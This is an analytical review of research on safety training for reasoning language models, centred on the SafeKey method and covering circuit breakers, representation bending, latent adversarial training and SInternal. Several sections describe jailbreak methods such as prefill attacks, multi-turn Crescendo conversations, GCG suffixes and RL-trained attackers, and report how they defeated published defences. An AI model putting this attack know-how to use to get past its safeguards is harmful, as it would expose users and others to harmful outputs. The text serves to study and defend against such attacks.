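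The resulting models gave fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks and other unfamiliar requests than models trained on the same data without the added objectives. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to changes in attention and hidden states. The behavioral improvement is fairly well supported, but the evidence about what caused it inside the model is much weaker.

### The sentence after the restatement

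A reasoning model usually starts by restating the request and then considers how to answer it. Zhou and colleagues write $X$ for the user's query, $U$ for the restatement, and $K$ for the next sentence, which they call the key sentence. If the model expresses concern in the key sentence, such as "Hmm, this is concerning", the rest of the response is usually safe. They call this a safety aha moment. If the model starts working on the task in the key sentence, the response is usually harmful.

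They checked this pattern by hand in 30 responses to harmful JailbreakBench requests from the distilled Llama 8B model and 30 from a version with supervised safety fine-tuning. Every response began with a restatement. A key sentence indicated whether the whole response was safe in 86.7% of the original model's responses and in all of the fine-tuned model's. The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks because the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to only 3% of JailbreakBench requests. Perhaps one of its 30 responses was harmful, so a key sentence that always raised a concern would nearly always have matched the outcome.

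The key sentence may also reflect a decision the model has already made. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four other reasoning models. A probe they trained on the hidden state at the first reasoning token, before the model had restated anything, predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 whether the model would eventually refuse. When they cut the reasoning off after its first 20% and generated several answers from that point, the answers were mostly consistent in whether they refused.

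An example from the SafeKey paper also suggests that the outcome can be settled before the key sentence. The user asks how to use someone else's credit card in a fictional dystopia. The plain fine-tuned model restates the task as figuring out "how someone might use another person's credit card" and goes on to explain. The SafeKey model restates it as figuring out "how to respond to this user's query" and declines to help. The restatements differ in much the same way as the two openings that Yamaguchi and colleagues found to have opposite effects on a request about identity theft. Swapping only the key sentence between two such responses and letting the model continue would show how much that sentence matters by itself.

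### Judging a request from its restatement

Zhou and colleagues noticed that a model's restatement of a jailbreak prompt often makes the harm plain even when the model goes on to comply. To measure this, they attacked the fine-tuned 8B model with WildJailbreak prompts and with X-Teaming, an automated method that spreads an attack over several conversation turns, and took 148 restatements from responses where the attack had succeeded. They then showed the same model each restatement without the original query and asked whether the user's intent was safe. The model answered correctly for 119 of them (80.4%), and GPT-4o answered correctly for 59.9%.

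The SafeKey paper concludes that the restatement contains useful safety information that ordinary fine-tuning does not teach the model to use. The main problem with this test is that all 148 requests were harmful, so it measures the share of harmful requests caught but not the false-alarm rate. A model that labeled everything unsafe would score 100%. If the 8B model also labeled 60% of harmless restatements unsafe, the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless restatements would be about 60%.

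GPT-4o's lower score makes this a serious possibility. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so if the restatements clearly described harmful requests, it should have flagged at least as many as the 8B model did. The 8B model may have scored higher partly because its safety training made it more likely to label text unsafe. WildJailbreak also includes harmless prompts that resemble its harmful ones, and restatements of the harmless prompts would be a suitable control.

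In a related test, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, took requests that had led a model to produce harmful content, showed them to the model again with its own reasoning, and asked it to assess the safety risk. The distilled Llama 8B model, without extra safety training, identified the risk in 82.0% of successful AdvBench requests but only 44.8% of successful WildJailbreak prompts. This test doesn't include harmless requests either, but the lower rate on WildJailbreak shows that a model can miss the harm in a disguised request even when asked to look for it.

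The gap between 44.8% and 80.4% is not clear evidence for the SafeKey approach, because the two tests differed in several ways. Zhou and colleagues removed the disguised query, which Miao and colleagues left in view, but the model in the SafeKey test had also had safety training, and some of its requests came from X-Teaming. Running both versions of the test on the same model and prompts would show whether hiding the query helps.

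### The two added objectives

The first objective adds two small classifiers, or heads, that predict from hidden states whether the query is safe. (These are unrelated to attention heads.) Let $e_i$ be the last layer's hidden state at token $i$. One classifier reads the average over the query and the restatement, and the other reads the average over the restatement only:

$$S_1 = H_1\!\left(\frac{1}{|X|+|U|}\sum_{i \in X,\,U} e_i\right), \qquad S_2 = H_2\!\left(\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U} e_i\right)$$

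Each classifier is a single linear layer, and each $S$ is a predicted probability. With $y = 1$ for one class of query and $y = 0$ for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{2} \beta_k \left[\,y \log S_k + (1-y)\log(1-S_k)\,\right]$$

Zhou and colleagues set both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to 0.5. For example, if $y = 1$ and the classifiers predict 0.6 and 0.9, the loss is $0.5 \times 0.51 + 0.5 \times 0.11 = 0.31$. Training can lower the loss by improving the classifiers or by changing the model so that its hidden states are easier to classify. The researchers discard the classifiers after training, so any lasting benefit has to come from changes to the model.

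The second classifier is useful because a long jailbreak can dominate the first average. If the query has 300 tokens and the restatement 30, the restatement makes up only one-eleventh of that average. However, the model can attend to the query while it processes the restatement, so the hidden states the second classifier uses may also contain information directly from the query.

The second objective trains the model to predict the key sentence without seeing the query. With $M$ standing for the masked query and $k_t$ for the tokens of the key sentence, the loss is

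$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(k_t \mid M, U, k_{<t})$$

If the key sentence in the training data is "But wait, isn't this illegal?", the model must learn to produce it from the restatement alone. This should strengthen the restatement's influence on what follows. For the masking to be complete, the restatement's tokens must also be unable to attend to the query, because otherwise their hidden states could still carry information from the query.

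This objective influences attention less directly than the classifiers influence hidden states. It contains no attention weights, and the model could satisfy it by changing what its attention heads send or how its MLPs use the restatement. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary supervised loss on the full response. Zhou and colleagues add the new terms only for the last 40% of training, because adding them early could interfere with the ordinary loss.

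### Training data and results

The training set has 1,000 harmful queries with safety reasoning and 915 harmless queries with helpful answers. It comes from *STAR-1*, by Wang, Tu and colleagues, who combined existing safety data sets, wrote safety policies, and generated reasoning that refers to those policies. To find the key sentences, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o where each restatement ended, then reviewed the cases where it ran to three sentences or more, which were under 10% of the data.

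The experiments applied SafeKey to 7B, 8B and 14B models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Each size also had a control, labeled SFT in the tables below, trained on the same 1,915 examples with only the ordinary loss. SFT and SafeKey therefore differ only in the added objectives.

Two of the safety tests, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, use plain harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues count the other four as more out-of-distribution:

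- WildChat has 370 real user queries that a moderation tool rated as likely to be harmful.
- WildJailbreak has 250 disguised requests.
- The multi-turn test has 143 attacks that build up over a conversation.
- The prefill test has 121 requests where the response already begins with 20 tokens of a harmful answer.

GPT-4o rated each response, including its reasoning, from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmfulness rate is the percentage of responses rated 5. The last column gives over-refusal on 250 harmless XSTest prompts, which is 100 minus the paper's non-refusal score. The non-refusal score appears to give half credit for some responses, since 82.6% of 250 is 206.5.

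| Size | Version | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | WildChat | WildJailbreak | Multi-turn | Prefill | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original | 37.4 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 66.1 | 5.6 |
| | SFT | 2.9 | 3.0 | 30.8 | 42.0 | 44.8 | 29.8 | 22.8 |
| | SafeKey | 0.3 | 1.0 | 28.6 | 22.4 | 37.8 | 16.5 | 29.6 |
| 8B | Original | 26.5 | 32.0 | 53.0 | 72.8 | 42.7 | 70.2 | 3.2 |
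| | SFT | 0.6 | 3.0 | 35.4 | 27.6 | 48.3 | 24.0 | 17.4 |
| | SafeKey | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 18.0 | 39.9 | 12.4 | 21.8 |
| 14B | Original | 13.7 | 28.0 | 37.0 | 56.4 | 37.1 | 48.8 | 2.6 |
| | SFT | 0.0 | 2.0 | 27.3 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 18.2 | 12.6 |
| | SafeKey | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 10.8 | 30.8 | 7.4 | 16.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning (SFT) nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, so SafeKey had little to improve there. Its gains are mostly on the other four tests, where its harmfulness rate was lower than SFT's at every model size.

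Safety training was generally successful, except against multi-turn attacks. On these attacks, ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did not reduce any model's harmfulness rate and raised it for two models, so although SafeKey improved on SFT, it left the rates only 3 to 6 points lower than before safety training.

Models trained with SafeKey also refuse harmless requests more often. Over-refusal on XSTest averaged 3.8% in the original models, 17.6% with SFT and 22.7% with SafeKey. Zhou and colleagues argue that such borderline requests are rare in practice and that general ability matters more. On tests of coding, math and general knowledge, SafeKey's average score was 0.2 points below SFT's and 0.8 above the original models'. But those tests contain almost nothing that could trigger a refusal, so they don't measure whether SafeKey makes models too cautious. Some of SafeKey's lower harmfulness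 rate could come from models refusing more requests of all kinds.

The judge seems reasonably reliable, since it agreed with human annotators on 92 of 100 sampled responses. In a set of 50 WildJailbreak responses, GPT-4o detected 17 of the 19 harmful responses and Llama Guard 3 detected 13. This suggests that studies using Llama Guard 3 may underestimate how often jailbreaks succeed.

Counting only ratings of 5 still misses some harm. The most common disagreement with human annotators involved reasoning that revealed harmful information but got a 4 because the response included a disclaimer. On multi-turn attacks, the 8B SafeKey model had a harmfulness rate of 39.9% but an average rating of 3.83, so many of the responses not rated 5 must also have been fairly harmful.

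### Which objective produced the gain

Zhou and colleagues also trained each model with only one of the added objectives. The table shows how many percentage points lower each version's harmfulness rate was than the SFT model's, averaged over the six safety tests.

| Size | Classifiers only | Masking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7.1 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| 8B | 6.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| 14B | 6.0 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
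| Average | 6.5 | 1.7 | 7.1 |

The classifiers account for nearly all of the improvement, and adding the masking objective lowers the rate by only about another 0.5 points. When the masking objective is used alone, two-thirds of its total gain comes from the 14B model. The two objectives overlap more than they reinforce each other, since their separate gains add up to 8.2 points and the combined gain is only 7.1, although the paper describes them as complementary.

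The abstract gives a larger improvement because it covers only the four out-of-distribution tests. This figure is written as 9.6% but is a difference in percentage points. Zhou and colleagues report reductions of 10.1, 9.4 and 9.2 points for the three model sizes, which average 9.6. The results table gives 10.5 for the 7B model, which would make the average 9.7. Either way, the average rate on these tests falls from about 32% to about 22%, a relative reduction of 30%. The classifiers alone achieve 9.0 of the 9.7 points, so they account for most of the improvement on unfamiliar prompts too.

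The masking objective gives the model extra practice at predicting key sentences, which might help even with the query visible. To test this, the researchers trained a version with the same extra practice but no masking, and its safety barely improved. This suggests that hiding the query helps, though only slightly.

The SafeKey paper also tests different inputs for the classifiers. Using both averages worked best. Replacing the average over the query and restatement with one over every token, including the rest of the response, gave the worst results. The paper interprets this as a sign that early safety signals matter most. Another explanation is that the full response makes the classifier's task too easy. A response that says "I should refuse" reveals the label, so the classifier can lower its loss without making the model represent the request any differently.

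### How much of the gain could be chance

With only 121 to 370 prompts in each out-of-distribution test, some differences between SFT and SafeKey could be due to which prompts happened to be in it. For two harmfulness rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ prompts, an approximate 95% margin of error for their difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the 7B model on WildJailbreak, the rate falls from 42.0% to 22.4% on 250 prompts. This 19.6-point drop has a margin of error of 8.0 points, so it is clearly more than sampling error. On multi-turn attacks, the same model's rate falls from 44.8% to 37.8% on 143 prompts. This 7.0-point drop is smaller than its margin of error of 11.4 points and could easily be chance.

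This formula treats the two models' answers as independent, but both models answered the same prompts. The multi-turn drop corresponds to 10 fewer harmful responses. This would be convincing evidence of improvement if SafeKey fixed 10 harmful responses and caused no new ones, but not if it fixed 30 and caused 20. The published rates are consistent with both cases.

Of the 12 comparisons on out-of-distribution tests, 8 show differences larger than their margins. The other 4 are the multi-turn results at all three sizes and the 7B result on WildChat. All three multi-turn results are drops, and they average 7.2 points, with a margin of about 6.5 if the results are independent. The results probably aren't independent, because all three models faced the same attacks.

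For the ablation, the same calculation gives a margin of roughly 1.7 points on gains averaged over all the tests and models. The classifiers' gain of 6.5 points is well above that margin, the masking objective's gain of 1.7 is about equal to it, and the extra 0.5 from adding the masking objective to the classifiers is well below it. SafeKey's rise in over-refusal, averaged over the three model sizes, is 5.1 points, slightly larger than its margin of 4.0.

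The paper gives only one result per version, so these margins don't account for variation between random seeds. The classifiers helped by a similar amount at all three sizes, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain their whole gain, but this consistency gives much less reason to rule out luck in the masking result.

### Attention from the key sentence to the restatement

The masking objective should make the key sentence depend more on the restatement. To look for this, Zhou and colleagues took 20 queries each from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, along with the SFT 8B model's responses, and marked the key sentences by hand. They then ran the same text through the SFT and SafeKey models and measured

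$$A_{KU} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K}\sum_{j \in U} A^{\text{last}}_{ij}$$

where $A^{\text{last}}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in the last layer, averaged over all heads. They measured attention from the key sentence to the query in the same way.

The model trained with SafeKey attended more to the restatement than the SFT model did, on both plain and disguised requests, but the two attended about equally to the query. The extra weight must have come from other tokens, such as the template or earlier words of the key sentence. Both models processed the same text, so the length of the restatement can't explain the difference.

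Averaging over heads can hide large changes in a few of them, and measuring only the last layer is also a problem. Attention in that layer can influence only the next token, because no later layer can use the information it gathers. The heads that other researchers have linked to refusal in Llama models are mostly in earlier layers, so this measure would not show whether SafeKey changed how those heads use the restatement.

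The attention result also fits poorly with the ablation, in which the masking objective contributes little to the safety gain even though it is the part most obviously designed to increase attention to the restatement. The paper compares attention only between SFT and full SafeKey, so it doesn't show which objective raises attention. If masking alone does, the attention change can't explain most of the safety gain, but it might if the classifiers raise attention too. The researchers had already trained models with one objective each, and measuring $A_{KU}$ in those models would distinguish these cases.

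The measurement shows a difference in the expected direction on 40 queries, but it doesn't show that this attention makes the model safer. To test that, researchers could block the key sentence from attending to the restatement in the SafeKey model and check whether harmful answers return.

### Whether hidden states became easier to classify

Zhou and colleagues tested the claim about hidden states by training the classifiers under two conditions. In the standard condition, the classifier loss could update the whole model. In the other, they froze the model once classifier training began, so only the classifiers could learn. For both the 8B and 14B models, the classifier loss during training was consistently lower in the standard condition and barely fell when the model was frozen.

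The SafeKey paper takes this as confirmation that the objective strengthens safety signals in the hidden states. But when the model is frozen, only a linear layer with a few thousand weights is trained, while the standard condition can adjust billions of weights to fit the same 1,915 examples. The loss should therefore fall further in the standard condition even if the resulting signal is useless on new prompts. The model could, for instance, learn a signal that only identifies the particular queries in its training set.

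The original hidden states may still have contained a safety signal, even though the loss stayed flat with a frozen model. Lee and colleagues found that linear probes could separate harmful from harmless prompts well even in base models. The classifiers in this test may have had too little training. With 1,915 examples and a batch size of 128, each epoch has about 15 steps, and the 8B model trained with the classifiers for only the last two of its five epochs, or about 30 steps. If the classifiers used the same learning rate as the model, 0.00001, a typical optimizer would move each classifier weight by only about 0.0003 in total.

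The test shows that the objective changes hidden states in a way the classifiers can use, at least on the training data. A fairer test would freeze the finished SFT and SafeKey models, train a new probe on each, and compare the probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless prompts with similar wording. A higher AUROC for SafeKey would be good evidence that it represents harm more clearly on the kinds of prompts where its behavior improved.

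The ablation is stronger evidence that the classifiers matter than either internal measurement. The data and the text loss were the same with and without them, so the classifier objective probably did lower the harmfulness rate. But its gradient passes through every layer, so it may have made the model more inclined to refuse anything that looks suspicious without improving harm recognition. The ablation table doesn't include over-refusal, so it's unclear whether the classifiers also caused SafeKey's higher refusal rate on harmless prompts. Training a version whose classifiers predict something irrelevant, such as the query's length, would show whether the safety labels matter or whether any extra classifier objective helps.

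### Distance from the original model

Zhou and colleagues also measured how far training moved each model away from harmful answers. They gave the models harmful requests from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, followed by the opening of a harmful response from the original model. At each token, they calculated the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model and each safety-trained model. The SafeKey model diverged more from the original than the SFT model did at every position up to the 50th token.

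This fits SafeKey's results on prefill attacks, which also begin the response with harmful text. These attacks are less likely to succeed when the model still has a good chance of switching to a safe response after 20 harmful tokens. If safety training had affected only the first few tokens, there would not be such a difference at the 50th token.

The greater divergence could reflect a move towards refusal or only a change in writing style. Damage to the model is an unlikely cause, given SafeKey's scores on general tests. Measuring how likely the model is to turn to a safety concern at each position would be more informative. The researchers measured the divergence on plain requests, on which SFT was already almost completely safe, so it doesn't directly explain the improvement on disguised requests.

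### Retraining SafeKey on other models

The closest thing to a replication is a study by Ri and colleagues, who trained four other reasoning models with SafeKey and, separately, with ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1. They tested the models on 2,500 difficult harmful prompts, mostly from WildJailbreak, and 2,885 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. Four classifiers judged whether each response was a refusal, and all other responses counted as compliance. The table shows the results for three of the models, in percent.

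| Model | Version | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Original | 86.9 | 6.0 |
| | STAR-1 | 41.0 | 45.5 |
| | SafeKey | 56.3 | 28.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Original | 47.3 | 38.5 |
| | STAR-1 | 35.8 | 45.3 |
| | SafeKey | 52.7 | 33.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 26.5 | 44.9 |
| | STAR-1 | 71.7 | 14.8 |
| | SafeKey | 71.0 | 19.4 |

In the original paper, models trained with SafeKey were safer than models given ordinary fine-tuning, but they refused more harmless prompts. Qwen and Phi models trained with SafeKey instead complied more often with harmful prompts and refused fewer harmless ones. Olmo 3 7B also refused fewer harmless prompts after SafeKey than after STAR-1 (36.9% against 49.8%). Both methods made GPT-OSS, which already had extensive safety training from OpenAI, comply far more often.

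These results do not refute the original finding, because the STAR-1 and SafeKey versions differed in more than the added objectives. Ri and colleagues trained the STAR-1 version on the 1,000 safety examples and the SafeKey version on those plus the 915 harmless queries that Zhou and colleagues had included to prevent over-refusal. The harmless queries alone could make a model refuse fewer requests of every kind, including harmful ones. The SafeKey versions also generally trained for 10 epochs instead of 5.

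The scoring also differs, so some of the high compliance rates could come from safe answers that change the subject. In the credit card example, the SafeKey model's final answer recommends ethical behavior and suggests seeing a financial counselor, without stating a refusal. That answer would get a low harmfulness score on GPT-4o's rating scale, but a classifier that detects refusals might count it as compliance.

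Ri and colleagues also repeated their probe at the first reasoning token. Its AUROC for predicting refusal fell by an average of 0.11 after training with STAR-1 or SafeKey. This isn't a direct test of SafeKey's classifiers, which predict whether the query is safe rather than whether the model will refuse. The probe also reads a position before most of the restatement, whereas SafeKey tries to strengthen signals across the query and restatement. A weaker signal at the first token could mean that refusal is now determined later, after the model has restated the request. Because the average combines STAR-1 and SafeKey, it doesn't isolate the effect of SafeKey's added objectives.

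A proper replication would train both versions on all 1,915 examples for the same number of epochs, with several seeds, and score them for harmful content as well as refusals. A version with only the classifiers would be an especially useful addition, since the original ablation suggests that they produce most of the benefit.

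## Other safety training that generalises, and what it changes inside

SafeKey is one of several training methods that make models safer on kinds of prompts they never saw in training. If its gains come from clearer hidden states or from more attention to the restated request, other methods with similar gains might show the same changes. Few studies have tested this. Most compare output probabilities or measure only the hidden states that the method's own loss is meant to change.

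### Why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave base and chat versions of Llama and Gemma models 330 harmful requests, each followed by a harmful answer. At every token of the answer, they measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

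Changing just the opening of a model's answer can make the model look safe. With GPT-4 as the judge, base Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead started the chat models' answers with harmful text, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

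Qi and colleagues attribute this to missing training examples. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, so the data doesn't show a model beginning a harmful answer and then stopping. In RL, a model that already opens with refusals is almost never penalised for continuing a harmful opening, because it almost never writes one.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues instead blame the gradients. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. A late token contributes only to its own term, and it depends on a longer context, which they think dilutes the signal. But the same would be true of pretraining, which teaches models to predict late tokens very well. Their evidence is also mainly output probabilities, not measured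 gradients.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the gradient of the supervised loss with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a refusal, the gradient there has size 0.95. Once the refusal is under way, the model might give the next word a probability of 0.95, and the size is then only 0.05. The model has little to learn from the later tokens because it can already finish a refusal when given the opening.

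Their proof assumes that these late probabilities approach 1. In the Llama models they measured, the probabilities leveled off at around 0.5, which leaves a gradient of 0.5 for a single example. Much of that gradient may cancel out across examples with different wording, but the effect is weaker than in the proof. This account fits well with Qi and colleagues'. Training on the rest of a refusal after its opening has little effect, and the data has no examples of recovering from a harmful opening.

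### Whether deeper changes make models more robust

Bach and colleagues looked for "base-favored" tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does, and treated them as signs of incomplete safety training. But each model's probabilities sum to 1, so such tokens exist wherever the two models differ. If training moves probability from "Sure" to "I", "Sure" becomes base-favored because the training worked. The number of these tokens fell over the course of the answer for harmless requests (from about 30 to 25) as well as for harmful ones (45 to 35), so some of their concentration early in the answer probably comes from chat training in general.

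Penalizing these tokens while the model wrote made it safer. In attacks that supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the penalty cut the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. The penalty pushes token probabilities further in the direction that training had already moved them, much as Jain and colleagues did with weights. This is good causal evidence about outputs, but it does not identify a hidden state or attention head.

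They then added the penalty to training. GCG, an attack that optimizes a suffix, succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat 51.0% of the time before this training and 0.4% after it. A simpler method from Qi and colleagues, which trains the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, did about as well, with GCG succeeding 1.6% of the time. Models trained with either method also resisted prefill attacks, but both methods had used harmful openings in training, so those attacks were not really out-of-distribution.

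Safety training can have a larger effect on late tokens without becoming deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of DPO suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and links this to better resistance to prefill attacks. The ratio was 2.7 between the 20th and 100th tokens, so suppression grew by a similar factor throughout the answer and did not shift towards later tokens.

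Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting a short harmful phrase partway through a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful, even after a long safe opening, so depth is not the whole problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before its reply. The divergence between the trained and untrained models peaked near the decision. Overwriting the decision changed the reply's safety in both directions, so the decision influences the reply but also gives an attacker a new target.

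All these measurements are of outputs, which safety training can change very little even at positions where harm is clearly detectable in the hidden states. Zhang and colleagues' assistant-header probes worked better as a harmful answer grew longer, but ordinary safety training changes the output least at these later positions.

### Circuit breakers and the tests that followed

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt harmful answers at any point by training the hidden states directly. Let $h$ be the original model's hidden state and $h'$ the new model's. Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

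$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\left(0, \cos(h, h')\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \lVert h - h' \rVert$$

The first loss applies to harmful answers, and the second to ordinary conversations and refusals, which the model should handle as before. If $h = (3, 4)$ on a harmful answer, changing it to $h' = (4, 3)$ leaves a loss of 0.96. Changing it to $(4, -3)$, at right angles to the original, reduces the loss to zero. Later layers then no longer receive the states from which they previously continued the harmful answer.

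The method lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's harmfulness rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers. The training data included none of these attacks, but the researchers used sample attacks from HarmBench to choose the method's settings, so the attacks were not wholly new to the method.

When the researchers supplied a harmful opening, the new model's hidden states diverged sharply in direction from the original model's, starting at layer 10, the first layer they had trained. The loss rewards this change, so the result shows that the training worked, but not that the change explains the resistance to new attacks.

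Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with a probe trained on the unchanged model's hidden states. Whenever the probe flagged a token, they replaced the answer with a refusal. Over five of the test settings, Llama's average harmfulness rate fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe and to 6.8% with a small neural network. Circuit breakers reached 3.1% at the same rate of over-refusal. The original hidden states already contained enough information to stop most of these attacks, so much of circuit breakers' gain may come from acting on that information rather than from making it clearer. However, the probe had an easier test because the attacks were not designed to evade it.

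Stronger attacks later defeated circuit breakers. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate by making a few changes to an attack on the model's input vectors. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a 100% success rate on HarmBench with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and warns against calling a defense robust after testing it only on fixed sets of attacks.

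In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied models' internal representations under Crescendo, an attack that leads a conversation step by step from harmless questions to a harmful one. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of automated attempts against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the original model.

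They then took five successful conversations and showed the model the final answer from each, preceded by varying amounts of the conversation. A neural network probe that had classified tokens from new single-turn answers with 99.9% accuracy usually labeled fewer tokens of the final answer as harmful when more of the conversation was included. The answer's text never changed, so the difference must come from the context.

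Circuit breakers greatly widened the visible gap between harmful and harmless single-turn answers, but this gave little protection in these conversations. A probe on the original model had already reached 99.7% accuracy, so the wider gap added almost nothing to what a probe could detect. The study's main weakness is that all five attacks succeeded. Without failed attacks for comparison, we cannot tell whether the probe's readings predict which conversations get past the defense.

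### Representation bending and latent adversarial training

Representation bending goes further than circuit breakers, whose loss stops falling once the new states are at right angles to the old ones. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, used a loss that keeps rewarding distance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Delta_{\text{safe}} \rVert - \alpha \lVert \Delta_{\text{unsafe}} \rVert - \beta\, C + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}$$

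Each $\Delta$ is the change in hidden states from the original model on that kind of text. $C$ is the average cosine similarity between the new model's hidden states on harmful requests, and this term pushes those states towards a common response. The KL term keeps the new model's output on safe text close to the original model's.

Averaged over eight tests, the harmfulness rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 34.0% to 3.1%, compared with 8.6% for circuit breakers that the researchers trained themselves. Over-refusal rose only slightly. The researchers count seven of the tests as out-of-distribution, but those tests were not necessarily harder, since the new model's highest harmfulness rate, 7.3%, was on the one in-distribution test.

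The model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts moved further apart, especially in later layers. The loss directly rewards this separation, and both the training data and these prompts came partly from WildJailbreak. Yousefpour and colleagues' plot of the original model shows two clusters, although they suggest that this model may not distinguish the two groups of prompts, since the representations lie close together.

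When forced to start complying, the new model continued with random, low-confidence tokens. The method can therefore block a harmful answer without a refusal, by breaking the model's ability to continue the answer. Fine-tuning on unsafe data can restore the harmful answers.

Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to the hidden states that make the model fail, then trains it to respond well despite them. Its developers reported better resistance to unforeseen attacks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines what the method changes inside Llama 2 7B Chat, but does not repeat those tests. After the training, two directions accounted for 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, up from 54% in the ordinary chat model. In plots, however, the harmful and harmless groups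 overlapped more than before. If that is also true in the full hidden states, it is the opposite of what SafeKey's explanation would predict.

Abbas and colleagues also ablated each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. The model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9%, the ordinary chat model 20.4%, and a version trained to withstand changes to its input vectors 38.1%. They conclude that latent adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to this ablation. The 3.5-point gap from the ordinary model could be chance, but the gap from the third model is too large for that. The test used plain requests, so it provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

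### Learning to judge answers instead of writing safe ones

In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models only to judge whether answers are safe, a method they call SInternal. They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied the assistant header.

Their motivation was that models with ordinary safety training are bad at judging whether answers are safe. They had three distilled DeepSeek models judge answers to WildJailbreak prompts and scored the verdicts with F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are unsafe with the share of unsafe answers that are flagged. Training on STAR-1, which SafeKey also used, made the models' own answers safer but lowered F1 in all three; in the 14B model it fell from 71.1 to 53.9. SInternal raised F1 to between 85.9 and 89.3.

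Those high scores are hard to interpret. The paper reports an F1 of 60.4 to 63.8 for random guessing. If guessing meant flipping a coin, 76% to 88% of the answers were unsafe, and a judge that labeled every answer unsafe would score 87 to 94, about as well as SInternal. If it meant guessing "unsafe" at the true rate, the same judge would score only 75 to 78. Separate accuracies for safe and unsafe answers would show how well SInternal tells them apart. SInternal also had an advantage because Claude 4 Sonnet both wrote its training examples and labeled the test answers.

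Zhang and colleagues built the training set by sampling eight answers per prompt from the model. For each harmful prompt, they kept one safe and one unsafe answer, and Claude wrote a critique and verdict for each. Including the harmless prompts, the set had about 6,000 examples, none of which trains the model to answer a user's request.

The table shows the percentage of final answers that Llama-Guard-3-8B classified as harmful. Fortress covers high-stakes requests such as threats to national security, Jailbreak-R1 uses prompts from an attacker trained with RL, and H-CoT and Trotter target the model's reasoning. The last column is the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not fully answer.

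| Size | Version | Fortress | WildJailbreak | Jailbreak-R1 | H-CoT | Trotter | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original | 39.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 100 | 23.7 | 9.2 |
| | STAR-1 | 33.2 | 30.0 | 15.3 | 98 | 32.3 | 22.8 |
| | SInternal | 22.6 | 21.6 | 11.8 | 92 | 19.7 | 10.4 |
| 8B | Original | 51.2 | 48.4 | 49.5 | 100 | 37.9 | 4.0 |
| | STAR-1 | 26.2 | 18.4 | 9.3 | 100 | 34.3 | 13.2 |
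| | SInternal | 18.6 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 94 | 26.3 | 8.0 |
| 14B | Original | 52.6 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 100 | 54.0 | 4.4 |
| | STAR-1 | 28.2 | 18.4 | 5.1 | 100 | 49.0 | 6.0 |
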